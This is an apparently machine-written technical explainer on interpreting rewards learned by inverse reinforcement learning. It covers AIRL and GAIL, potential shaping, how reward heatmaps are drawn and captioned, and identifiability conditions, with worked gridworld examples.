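# Picturing learned reward functions: state heatmaps, pixel saliency maps and how to check them

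## Rewards learned from demonstrations, and two ways to picture them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recordings of a driver, a robot arm or another program carrying out a task. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each step a number, chosen so that the recorded behaviour would earn a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

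The reward function learned by IRL is often a neural network whose weights mean little to a reader, so researchers visualise it. For a small world such as a maze, they make a reward heatmap, which colours each position by its learned reward. If the network takes images as input, they make a saliency map, which marks the pixels that the predicted reward is sensitive to. Both pictures can mislead, often for one of three reasons that stem from how the reward is defined and trained. The network may contain terms that change its values without changing the optimal behaviour. Its values are unreliable in places the demonstrations never reached. It may also mix the expert's goal with the expert's habits.

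### The task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a task in RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). One example is a small gridworld used for experiments in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Its *states* are the cells of an n × n board. The agent starts in one corner, and the episode ends at a goal cell in the opposite corner. The four *actions* are attempts to move north, south, east or west. The *transition probabilities* specify how likely an action is to lead to each next state. Here a move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. The *reward function* assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s'. In this gridworld the reward is −1 for every step, so shorter routes have a higher total reward. The *discount factor* γ, between 0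 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Ng and colleagues set it to 1, so late rewards count in full.

A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected *return*, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the optimal policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how good an action is compared with following the optimal policy.

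To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that moves on the board never slip. Each step has a reward of −1, so a cell four steps from the goal has value −4. A step towards the goal leaves three more to go, so its Q is −1 − 3 = −4 and its advantage is 0. A step away leaves five, so its Q is −1 − 5 = −6 and its advantage is −2. The reward in this world is the same everywhere, while the value rises steadily towards the goal.

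Experts make mistakes, and an IRL method that assumed optimal behaviour could not explain even one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to model the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. This makes mistakes unlikely instead of impossible. Value, Q and advantage all have "soft" versions under this model, and the expert's policy is π(a|s) = exp A(s, a), where A is the soft advantage. An action whose soft advantage is 2 lower than another's is chosen about one seventh as often.

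### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They thought this could be useful for apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill by example, and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The randomising model rules out that reward if the expert visibly prefers some actions to others, but many other rewards still fit the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer divide the differences between these rewards into those that never change the optimal policy, which can be ignored when training an agent, and those that do change it, though perhaps only in states the expert never visited. *Reward Models in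 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed.

Ho and Ermon (2016) argued in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if the goal is to produce good actions, one may as well learn the policy directly from the expert's behaviour, without learning a reward. Many IRL algorithms solved a full RL problem in every round of reward fitting, which took a lot of computation, and their inventors then judged them by the quality of the resulting actions.

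One answer is that a reward transfers better than a policy to a changed environment. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If someone moves a wall in a maze, a copied policy follows the old route into the wall, whereas a reward for reaching the goal lets RL find another route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built that maze in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and made transfer the main test of their method. However, the argument holds only if the reward has captured the goal. A reward for repeating the expert's moves, which Fu and colleagues call *entangled*, is no more portable than the policy it came from. A *disentangled* reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics considered.

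The other answer is that one can inspect a reward. That takes some knowledge of what the training produces.

### The adversarial training loop

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, and the method of Fu and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, share a training scheme with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second learns to separate them from real data. In place of the sample-producing network there is a policy. The second network is the *discriminator* D, a classifier of transitions. In AIRL the loop runs as follows, starting from a stock of expert trajectories and an untrained policy:

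1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train D on the expert's transitions and the learner's, so that its output approaches the probability that a transition came from the expert.
3. Turn that output into a reward, log D − log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy on this reward with any RL algorithm.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new policy.

If D gives a transition a 0.9 probability of being the expert's, the reward is log 9, about 2.2. At 0.5 the reward is 0, and at 0.1 it is −2.2. The policy therefore moves towards transitions that look like the expert's, which makes the two harder for the classifier to tell apart in the next round. If training succeeds, no classifier can distinguish the final policy's behaviour from the expert's.

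GAIL's discriminator D(s, a) can be any network whose output lies between 0 and 1. (Ho and Ermon reverse the labels, so D is high on the learner's transitions and the policy minimises log D as a cost, but the mechanism is the same.) GAIL works well for learning a policy. On most of the simulated walking and running tasks that Ho and Ermon tried, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. But D makes a poor reward, because it compares the expert with the current learner. The contrast fades as the learner improves, until at the ideal end point D is one half everywhere. Fu and colleagues reject D as a reward for that reason.

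Their own method keeps the loop and changes the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, a number the program can simply look up and fill in. The network only has to learn f. Putting this D into step 3 shows what the form buys, because the terms cancel and leave

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

The second part, −log π(a|s), is large for actions the policy rarely takes, so it is the expert model's bonus for randomising, described above. The first part, f, plays the role of the reward and can remain informative after D has become constant.

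Fu and colleagues point out that an unrestricted f(s, a) tends to score each action by comparing it with what the expert would have done, which reproduces the entangled reward. Their method for separating the goal from the rest relies on an older result about rewards.

### Potential shaping

RL researchers have long added extra rewards to a task to speed up learning, but this can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a toy example with a bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give a net reward of 1, so the agent can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose simulated cyclist rode in circles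 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because they had rewarded progress towards the goal but forgotten to penalise movement away from it.

Ng and colleagues found the form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, and add the discounted difference in potential across each transition:

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The cyclist who gains 3 by going forward now loses 3 by going back, so the loop no longer yields a net reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that this change preserves the optimal policy for every Φ and any transition probabilities. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves it. The paper's abstract adds that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. Gleave and Toyer show that potential shaping also preserves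 the optimal policy for the randomising expert, the case that matters for AIRL.

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of each state and from the Q of every action there, so the difference between them, the advantage, doesn't change. On the earlier board without slips, the reward was −1 for every step. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the shaped reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The shortest routes are still the best, but drawings of the two rewards would have almost nothing in common.

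AIRL makes room for such terms inside the discriminator by splitting f in two:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Both g and h are learned networks. The h terms have exactly the form of a potential difference and are meant to absorb the shaping, which should leave only the reward itself in g. Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot reward particular actions, and one can plot it as a single number per cell. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the moves are deterministic, the layout of the transitions meets a further condition and the training reaches its optimum. They also allow a version in which g takes the action as an input. The guarantee does not cover that version, but it can imitate better. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, it scored 1839.8, close to the expert's 1811.2,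 while the state-only version scored 891.9.

### Why look at the reward, and with which picture

Most research on explaining RL agents focuses on their behavior rather than on learned reward functions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action, with no separate category for learned reward functions.

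*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argues for examining a learned reward directly. The usual way to check one is to train a policy on it and watch rollouts, which are recordings of the policy in action. If the agent wanders into a corner of the maze and stays there, the learned reward may be highest in that corner, or the reward may be fine and the RL algorithm may have failed to find the goal. The rollout looks the same in both cases, but the two faults need different repairs. Examining the reward directly rules out the RL algorithm as a source of error, and it can be done before any policy has been trained.

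Michaud and colleagues' second, more speculative reason is that objectives, they suggest, tend to be simpler than the means of achieving them. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, a passenger being driven to the airport in a strange city cannot predict the driver's next turn but knows where the car will end up. They expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable. This seems plausible for objectives, but it is less clear for a network trained to approximate one. The network may compute a simple objective in a roundabout way, and they found cases of this in their own experiments.

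Researchers can skip the pictures and measure the learned reward against the true one only in a benchmark. Elsewhere, nobody has the true reward written down, which is why they use demonstrations.

A heatmap shows where reward is high. Fu and colleagues drew two early examples for AIRL. One shows a random MDP with 16 states, shaded from white for 0 to dark blue for 1. The other shows their maze, with the start and the goal marked so that the reader can check whether the bright region is in the right place. Heatmaps suit a world small enough to lay out on a page and a reward that assigns one number to each state. They don't suit the reward networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on Atari, which take four stacked greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input. That is 28,224 numbers, with far too many possible combinations to colour in.

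A saliency map shows which parts of a single input image would change the reward if they were altered. It doesn't show whether the reward for that image is high or low. Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions.

Their example, adapted from earlier work on imitation learning, shows why one might want both kinds of picture. A system learns a reward for driving by watching a human. Whenever the human brakes, an indicator lights up on the dashboard, and the system learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. A plot of reward across traffic situations would show high values wherever the human braked, so the reward would look correct. Only a map over the pixels would reveal that it depends on the light.

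## How a reward heatmap is drawn

Drawing a trained reward network as a coloured grid requires choosing which output to plot, how to reduce a reward on transitions to one number per cell, what values to fix for any variables the grid can't show, and how to assign colours to numbers. Different choices can produce very different maps of the same network.

### Which output to plot

An AIRL discriminator contains several functions that a programmer might call the reward. The table lists what each function's output approaches in a maze where only the goal cell gives a reward, the agent may stay there, and the discount factor is 0.9. It assumes that training succeeds perfectly and that the conditions of Fu and colleagues' proof hold. The state value in the table excludes the bonus for randomising actions.

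| Output | Value after ideal training | Map of the maze |
|---|---|---|
| D | ½ for every transition | one flat colour |
| log D − log(1 − D), which trains the policy | 0 for every transition | one flat colour |
| f | the expert's soft advantage | darker where the expert hesitates |
| g | the true reward plus a constant | one bright cell at the goal |
| h | the optimal value plus a constant | a glow around the goal, a tenth weaker with each step away |

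The network rewards the agent only for being at the goal, not for getting closer to it. A reader can easily conclude otherwise by mistaking the shaping part h for the reward, because h shows a bright goal with a smooth slope leading up to it, which is what many people expect a good reward to look like.

The map of f shows how sure the expert is of its move, because f is the soft advantage, which equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If the expert goes up with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1, f is −0.36 for up and −2.30 for the rest, and the average weighted by those probabilities is −0.94. In a cell where the expert picks among the four moves at random, the average is −1.39. These averages don't depend on the distance to the goal, so a cell beside the goal and one at the far end of a corridor get the same colour if the expert is equally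 sure of its move in both.

Real training does not reach the ideal, so a map of D usually still shows where the learner behaves differently from the expert.

In the open-source Python library imitation, the choice is between two similarly named properties of the AIRL trainer. According to the documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, `reward_train` is used to train the policy, and `reward_test` is the unshaped version. imitation builds a shaped network by adding a base reward and a potential, which correspond to g and h, so a heatmap of `reward_train` from such a network includes the shaping.

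Another choice is whether to plot the raw or the processed reward. imitation's *Reward Networks* describes a wrapper that standardises the reward by its running mean and variance, which helps stabilise policy training. The library saves this wrapper along with the network, so a plot made from a saved file may show either version. By default, the wrapper also updates its running statistics each time it computes a processed reward. If a script computes rewards for the maze in batches, the first and last cells can therefore be on slightly different scales unless the programmer turns the updating off.

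Researchers often don't state in the caption which output they plotted. Fu and colleagues note under their maze map that there is little shaping, but they don't name the function shown. It is presumably g, since the state-only version was the one that transferred. Yu, Yu and colleagues, in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, show similar maps for a maze whose goal moves between tasks. They explain the star, the circle and the black barrier, but don't identify the output or give the colour scale.

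### From transitions to cells

A state-only reward already has one number per cell. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of human feedback, uses state-only rewards on its grids. Only its control tasks use rewards that depend on the action. The basic reward network in the imitation library takes both the state and the action as input by default, so it gives four numbers per cell on a board with four moves.

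AIRL's f also takes the next state as an input. On a slippery board, the same move from the same cell can lead to different cells, and f has a different value for each. Fu and colleagues describe f in such stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Getting one number per action requires averaging f over those cells, using either the transition probabilities or many samples.

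Now suppose that one cell has rewards of 1, 0, −1 and 0 for moving up, right, down and left.

The mean over actions is 0, the same as for a cell where every move gives 0, so the two cells look identical on the map even though only the first has a best and a worst move.

The maximum over actions is 1. This shows the reward for the best action but hides the penalty for moving down. The cell would look the same if that penalty were −100.

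The average under a policy weights each action's reward by the probability that the policy takes that action. For a policy that goes up with probability 0.7 and takes each other action with probability 0.1, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. This is the reward the agent would collect there on average, which may be the most useful number for predicting its behaviour. But the map now mixes the reward with the policy, so retraining the policy will change the colours even if the reward network stays the same.

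One can also colour each cell by the reward for entering it. The four numbers then count towards the neighbouring cells, with the 1 going to the cell above and the −1 to the cell below, and this cell takes its colour from its neighbours' moves into it. If those moves give different rewards, the rewards need averaging. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that reward depends only on the state the agents arrive in, so this reduction loses nothing in *MA-UITD*, their method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents. In Fu and colleagues' random MDP, the reward is for acting *from* a particular state. A reader who confuses the two conventions will place the bright region one step away from where it belongs.

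Sometimes all the simple reductions fail at once. The shaped reward from the board without slips was 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The goal is in a corner, so an interior cell has two moves of each kind. The mean over actions is therefore −1 and the maximum is 0 in every interior cell. Each map shows a single colour across the interior, even though the reward separates good moves from bad ones in every cell.

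Showing each action separately avoids this problem. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) divide each square of a 10 × 10 grid into four triangles, one per direction, with a circle in the middle for staying put. In the example cell, the top triangle would be bright, the bottom one dark and the other two neutral. On a deterministic grid, this shows the entire reward function. The plot has to show up to 500 values instead of 100. It is still legible at this size but probably wouldn't be for a much larger grid.

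### Slices of larger states

Triangles can show only a finite number of transitions. Mountain car, a standard control task, has infinitely many, so Jenner and Gleave plotted its reward over time along expert trajectories instead of drawing a grid. These curves show the exact reward, but only for the states on those trajectories.

When the state has more than two variables, the researcher can still draw a map by taking a slice, which means varying two variables, usually a position, and holding the rest at chosen values. If a reward favours stopping in a parking bay, the slice at zero speed has a bright spot at the bay, but the slice at 30 km/h does not. A reader who sees only the 30 km/h slice could conclude that the network never learned where the bay is.

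The choice matters even more with several agents. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, two agents have to cover two landmarks. The agents' positions and velocities and the landmarks' positions make twelve numbers. The map varies only the two for one agent's arrival position and holds the other agent, the landmarks and the velocities fixed. Fixing the velocities is harmless because the reward network receives only distances, but fixing the other agent's position can mislead, since the better landmark for one agent depends on where its partner is.

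A one-dimensional version of the task shows how large the effect can be. The landmarks are at 0 and 10, and the reward is minus the sum of each landmark's distance to its nearest agent. If the partner stands at 0, an agent at position x earns −(10 − x), so the map is brightest at 10. If the partner stands at 10, the agent earns −x, so the map is mirrored and brightest at 0. Averaging the two maps doesn't help, because the result is −5 at every position, which appears as one uniform color.

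The safest approach is to print several slices, choosing fixed values that differ in ways that ought to matter. Another option is to restrict the reward so that it needs no slicing. For recordings of pairs of mice, Zhang and colleagues built each animal's reward from separate terms for its own position, the other's position and the distance between them, and each term has its own plot. However, a sum of these terms cannot express every interaction. For instance, it may not capture a preference for one corner only when the partner is in the opposite corner.

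### Colours and scales

Colouring the heatmap doesn't change the network, but readers treat the colours as the reward. So it matters whether an agent trained on the displayed numbers would behave the same way as one trained on the network's original output.

The mildest adjustment is to add or subtract a constant. Fu and colleagues shift the true and learned rewards of their random MDP to the same mean before plotting, which is sensible because AIRL determines g only up to a constant. After this shift, a learned reward of 6 in the one rewarding state and 5 elsewhere gets the same colours as a true reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

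*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why the shift is harmless in a discounted task that never ends. Adding a constant c to the reward is potential shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 and the shaping term is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

The argument fails if episodes can end. Jenner and Gleave note that potential shaping must then give terminal states a potential of zero, which rules out a potential of −10 in every state. A shift adds the same total to every episode if all episodes have the same length, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can reverse the task if the agent's behaviour decides when an episode ends. Adding 2 to every reward on the earlier board makes each step earn 1 instead of −1, so an agent that walks straight to the goal from four steps away collects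 4, while one that wanders and takes a hundred steps to get there collects 100.

The developers of the imitation library warn that in two popular benchmarks of this kind, an algorithm only has to learn the sign of the reward. Mountain Car ends when the agent succeeds, so any constant negative reward makes it hurry. CartPole ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward makes the agent keep it up. By default, the library blocks AIRL and GAIL training on such tasks. A heatmap centred on its own mean discards the sign of the reward.

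Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe whether or not episodes end, but it changes how often the randomising expert makes mistakes. In a one-step choice, doubling the gap between two rewards from 2 to 4 makes the worse action about 1/55 as likely as the better one, down from about 1/7. A rescaled map can still show what the expert is trying to achieve, but not how strongly it should prefer one action to another.

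Many papers combine both adjustments and stretch each map separately to fill the colour range. Baur and colleagues normalise linearly for each type of feedback, so a map learned from demonstrations and one learned from ratings have different scales. They point out that this would not affect the policy, which is correct in the discounted, never-ending setting in which they define their method. But it limits how the maps can be compared. One network's rewards might run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 0.01, the second being little more than noise, and after stretching they look equally vivid. The stretched maps still show whether both are brightest in the same cell, or whether one cell's reward is halfway between those of two others, but not whether a cell earns more in one map than in the other, whether one reward is stronger, or whether either is far from flat.

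Zhang and colleagues use three color-scale conventions in a single paper. For each mouse, they plot the position and distance terms on a common range, so the reader can see which term matters most to that mouse, but not whether a term matters more to one mouse than to another. Other maps have independent scales, some symmetric around zero, with blue for negative and red for positive.

A symmetric color scale works well when zero is meaningful, such as when the reward's sign determines how long the agent tries to stay. But AIRL's g includes an arbitrary constant, so the border between red and blue could fall anywhere.

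Clipping is riskier, since it gives every value beyond some limit the same colour. Suppose one route collects rewards of 2 and 2 while another collects 5 and 0. Without discounting, the second route is better, with a total of 5 against 4. Clipping the scale at 2 changes the displayed totals to 4 for the first route and 2 for the second, so the first looks better. Clipping can still be useful when one extreme cell would otherwise make differences between the other cells hard to see, but the reader needs to know the limit and which cells exceed it.

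### What a caption needs

The caption should give the output, the reduction, the fixed variables and the scale. It should also give any shift and explain how episodes end, because readers need both to tell whether the shift was harmless. For the two-landmark task, the caption could be: "State-only output g of AIRL, without normalisation. Agent 1's position varies; agent 2 is at the left landmark and both velocities are zero. Linear colours from −0.2 to 1.1, shared with the map of the true reward, after shifting both to mean zero. No clipping. Every episode lasts 50 steps." If the reward also depended on actions, the caption would need to explain how the actions were combined and, if the map shows an average, which policy was used.

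## Why one behaviour fits many reward maps

Even a perfectly captioned heatmap may not show the reward the expert was pursuing, because many rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour and their maps can look nothing alike. Some of the differences between these rewards never matter for training but distort the heatmap, while others cause no trouble until the environment changes.

### Shaping in a four-cell corridor

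Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition. Over a whole trajectory, nearly all of these additions cancel. For three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the episode ends in s₃, the potential there is zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. Either way, every trajectory from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the best trajectory doesn't change.

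A corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right, shows the effect on a map. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. The agent can move left or right, but a wall keeps it in cell 1 if it moves left from there. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to go right everywhere, and the optimal values V* of the four cells are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. The table gives the true reward and two shaped versions of it. The first uses V* as the potential, and the second uses a potential of 5 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere.

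| Move | True reward | Shaped with Φ = V* | Shaped with Φ = 5 in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left (stays) | 0 | −0.081 | −0.5 |
| Cell 1, right | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Cell 2, left | 0 | −0.171 | 4.5 |
| Cell 2, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3, left | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Cell 3, right (goal) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With Φ = V*, every step right is worth 0, including the one into the goal, so a map of the maximum over actions is blank. A map of the mean over actions falls towards the goal and is lowest in cell 3, right beside it. This is because a step left from cell 2 or 3 delays the goal by two steps, which loses 19% of the cell's value, and cell 3 has the highest value. Another ordinary map colours each cell by the average reward for entering it. The same six rewards then give the four cells −0.126, −0.095, 0 and 0, so this map rises towards the goal, the opposite of the mean over actions.

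The other potential makes cell 1 look like a goal on the map. Entering it from cell 2 gives a reward of 4.5, while the real goal gives 1. But the agent gains nothing by going there, because it then gets a penalty of 5 for leaving or 0.5 for each step it stays. Either way, the penalty totals 5 if the agent leaves or stays forever, or 4.5 after one more step of discounting, which exactly cancels the reward for entering. From cell 2, going right is still better than going left by 0.171, as it was under the true reward. The same would hold if the potential were 5,000, so a cell's brightness alone is no evidence that it is a goal.

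### What the discriminators converge to

Adversarial training produces this kind of shaping without anyone adding it. GAIL's discriminator, once fully trained against a fixed learner, outputs the expert's share of each transition. If a transition makes up 3% of the expert's steps and 2% of the learner's, the output is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6. Once the learner matches the expert, the two frequencies are equal, so the output is 0.5 everywhere. Any pattern still in the map is left over from incomplete training, so two runs on the same demonstrations can produce different patterns. The map also doesn't show how common a transition is, since one with frequencies of 0.03% and 0.02% gets the same colour as one with 3% and 2%.

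AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5, which its form allows only if exp(f) = π(a|s). An unrestricted f(s, a) therefore becomes log π(a|s), the entropy-regularised (soft) advantage, and its map shows what the expert does. In a cell where the expert always turns left to avoid a wall, left gets the highest score and would keep it even if someone removed the wall.

The corridor column for Φ = V* uses the ordinary advantage, in which the best move scores exactly 0. The entropy-regularised version would look quite different. Randomising between two moves earns a bonus of up to 0.69 per step, or 6.9 over an endless walk, while the goal reward is only 1. An expert maximising reward plus bonus would therefore linger in the corridor, stepping from cell 3 into the goal only about 1.4% of the time. The logarithm of that probability is −4.3, so the move into the goal would be the darkest on the map.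 A goal reward of 100 would be enough to make this expert head for the goal promptly.

In practice, AIRL training also falls short of the ideal. Fu and colleagues warn that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, so the final reward may fit only the behaviour of the last few policies. To reduce this, they train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. The problem matters for a map because most of its cells may be places that only an early, unskilled policy visited.

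### When a state-only reward is the right one

To remove the shaping, Fu and colleagues make the learned reward depend only on the current state. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, that the environment is *decomposable*, and that IRL recovers a state-only reward whose optimal policy is correct in the training environment. The recovered reward then equals the true one up to a constant, so its optimal policy is also correct under all other dynamics.

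The proof compares the two rewards. If they share an optimal policy under the entropy-regularised model, their Q-functions differ only by some function f of the state (unrelated to the network f above), and the rewards differ by

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. In a deterministic environment, this means f must be equal in all the states the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked. They also count two states as linked if a chain of links connects them, and they call an environment decomposable if all its states are linked. In that case f is the same everywhere and the difference between the rewards is a constant.

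The corridor passes the test. Cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 leads to cells 2 and 4, so links connect all four cells. The link between cells 1 and 2 exists only because an agent in cell 1 can bump into the wall and stay there.

This proof has a gap when outcomes are random, because equal expectations of f do not imply equal values of f. For example, suppose every action moves the agent to a cell chosen uniformly at random. All the cells are linked, but the agent's choices make no difference, so every state-only reward explains the expert's behaviour equally well. The separate guarantee for AIRL's g avoids this problem because it assumes deterministic moves.

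The converse, Theorem 5.2, is that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Fu and colleagues prove it with a small example. From a start state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so the expert cycles between S and A. A different reward gives 1 for action a, −1 for action b and 0 for the return to S. It produces the same behaviour and amounts to shaping the true reward with a potential of 1 in A and −1 in B. If the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B, the second reward still gives 1 for a, and an agent trained on it visits B on every round.

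As stated, the theorem is too strong. Ng, Harada and Russell's result covers any transition probabilities, so a shaping term that depends on the next state *actually reached* does no harm when the actions are swapped. The harm in the example comes from attaching the shaping to the action instead. A reward with next-state shaping can train a perfect policy in a rebuilt maze and still show a false goal on its map, so successful transfer does not prove that a map is readable.

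### Black and white squares

Fu and colleagues note that all the environments in their experiments satisfy decomposability, and that one can achieve it by letting the agent stay put in every state. An ordinary-looking gridworld can fail it. (The case below is an original derivation from their definition and does not appear in their paper.)

On a grid coloured like a chessboard, an agent must move one square north, south, east or west at each step, and moves off the board are not available. Every move therefore takes it to a square of the other colour. This means that links only join squares of the same colour, so no chain of links joins a black square to a white one. Slipping in a random direction doesn't change this, since all of a square's neighbours have the same colour.

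So f can take one value on white squares and another on black ones. Suppose f is 0 on white and 1 on black, with γ = 0.9. The recovered reward minus the true reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 on white squares and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 on black ones. The recovered reward is state-only and has the right optimal policy, because the colours alternate whatever the agent does. But if the true reward is 1 on a single black goal square and 0 elsewhere, the map shows 0 at the goal, −1 on the other black squares and 0.9 on every white square, so half the board is brighter than the goal.

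This reward also fails to transfer. If the agent gets a fifth action, waiting, the best plan under the recovered reward is to stop on a white square and collect 0.9 per step, worth 9 in total, while waiting at the goal earns nothing.

A single square where the agent can wait would have linked the two colours and ruled out the checkerboard. Many gridworlds contain such squares by accident, since moving into the outer wall leaves the agent in place. A smooth neural network that takes coordinates as input also seems unlikely to produce a checkerboard by itself, but storing the reward as a table with one entry per cell does nothing to prevent one.

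### The rank condition

Other researchers found decomposability hard to accept for different reasons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect the complaints about AIRL, one of which is that the condition is overly idealised. They propose an algebraic condition instead, and Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop it further:

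rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition holds if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value after one step equals their current value in every state.

The argument for it has three weak points. First, it requires γ to approach 1, because the matrix γP − I has full rank for any smaller γ. Second, it averages over the expert's actions, which leaves one equation per state and discards the comparison between actions that Fu and colleagues' proof depends on. Third, it finds f by setting the right-hand side of the equations to zero, but that side is the unknown error in the reward, so this step comes close to assuming the conclusion.

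The chessboard shows that these details matter. On a connected grid with no exit, the rank condition holds, because a function that equals the weighted average of its neighbours at every square must be constant. The false checkerboard still survives, and the gap between white and black squares grows from 1.9 at γ = 0.9 towards 2 as γ approaches 1.

The rank condition can also fail when the reward is identifiable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a three-state example that meets decomposability but not the rank condition. The expert never leaves state 1 or 3, and from state 2 it moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3. Two different setups produce this same matrix P. In the first, the expert picks at random among three deterministic moves, so f must be equal in all three states and the reward is known up to a constant. In the second, every action from state 2 gives the same probabilities,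 so the expert's choices are uninformative.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou then argue that large environments almost always satisfy the condition. They model an unknown P by drawing each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the next states equally likely. As the number of states grows, exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and the others approach 1, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. They confirm this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, and conclude that poor transfer must come from the RL algorithm used inside AIRL. But this distribution lets the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas in a maze it can reach at most a few neighbours, so nearly every entry of P is zero. The extension to obstacles covers only a limited number of them, and in the simulations the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers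 grow.

A better condition compares the actions directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates an earlier result for an expert whose reward doesn't depend on the action. The test subtracts each action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank |S| − 1. This happens when only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The corridor passes, while the chessboard and the environment with random jumps fail, as they should.

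### Which differences remain

The discussion so far assumed that the reward depends only on the state. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let it also depend on the action and the next state, and work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. That set of rewards depends on how the expert chooses its actions.

If the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by *S'-redistribution*, or by both. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, which picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their ordinary Q-values. S'-redistribution changes the reward for individual next states but keeps the average for each state and action, so transitions that never happen can have any reward. If a move succeeds with probability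 0.8 and slips with probability 0.2, a reward of 0 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 1 for success and −4 for a slip, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

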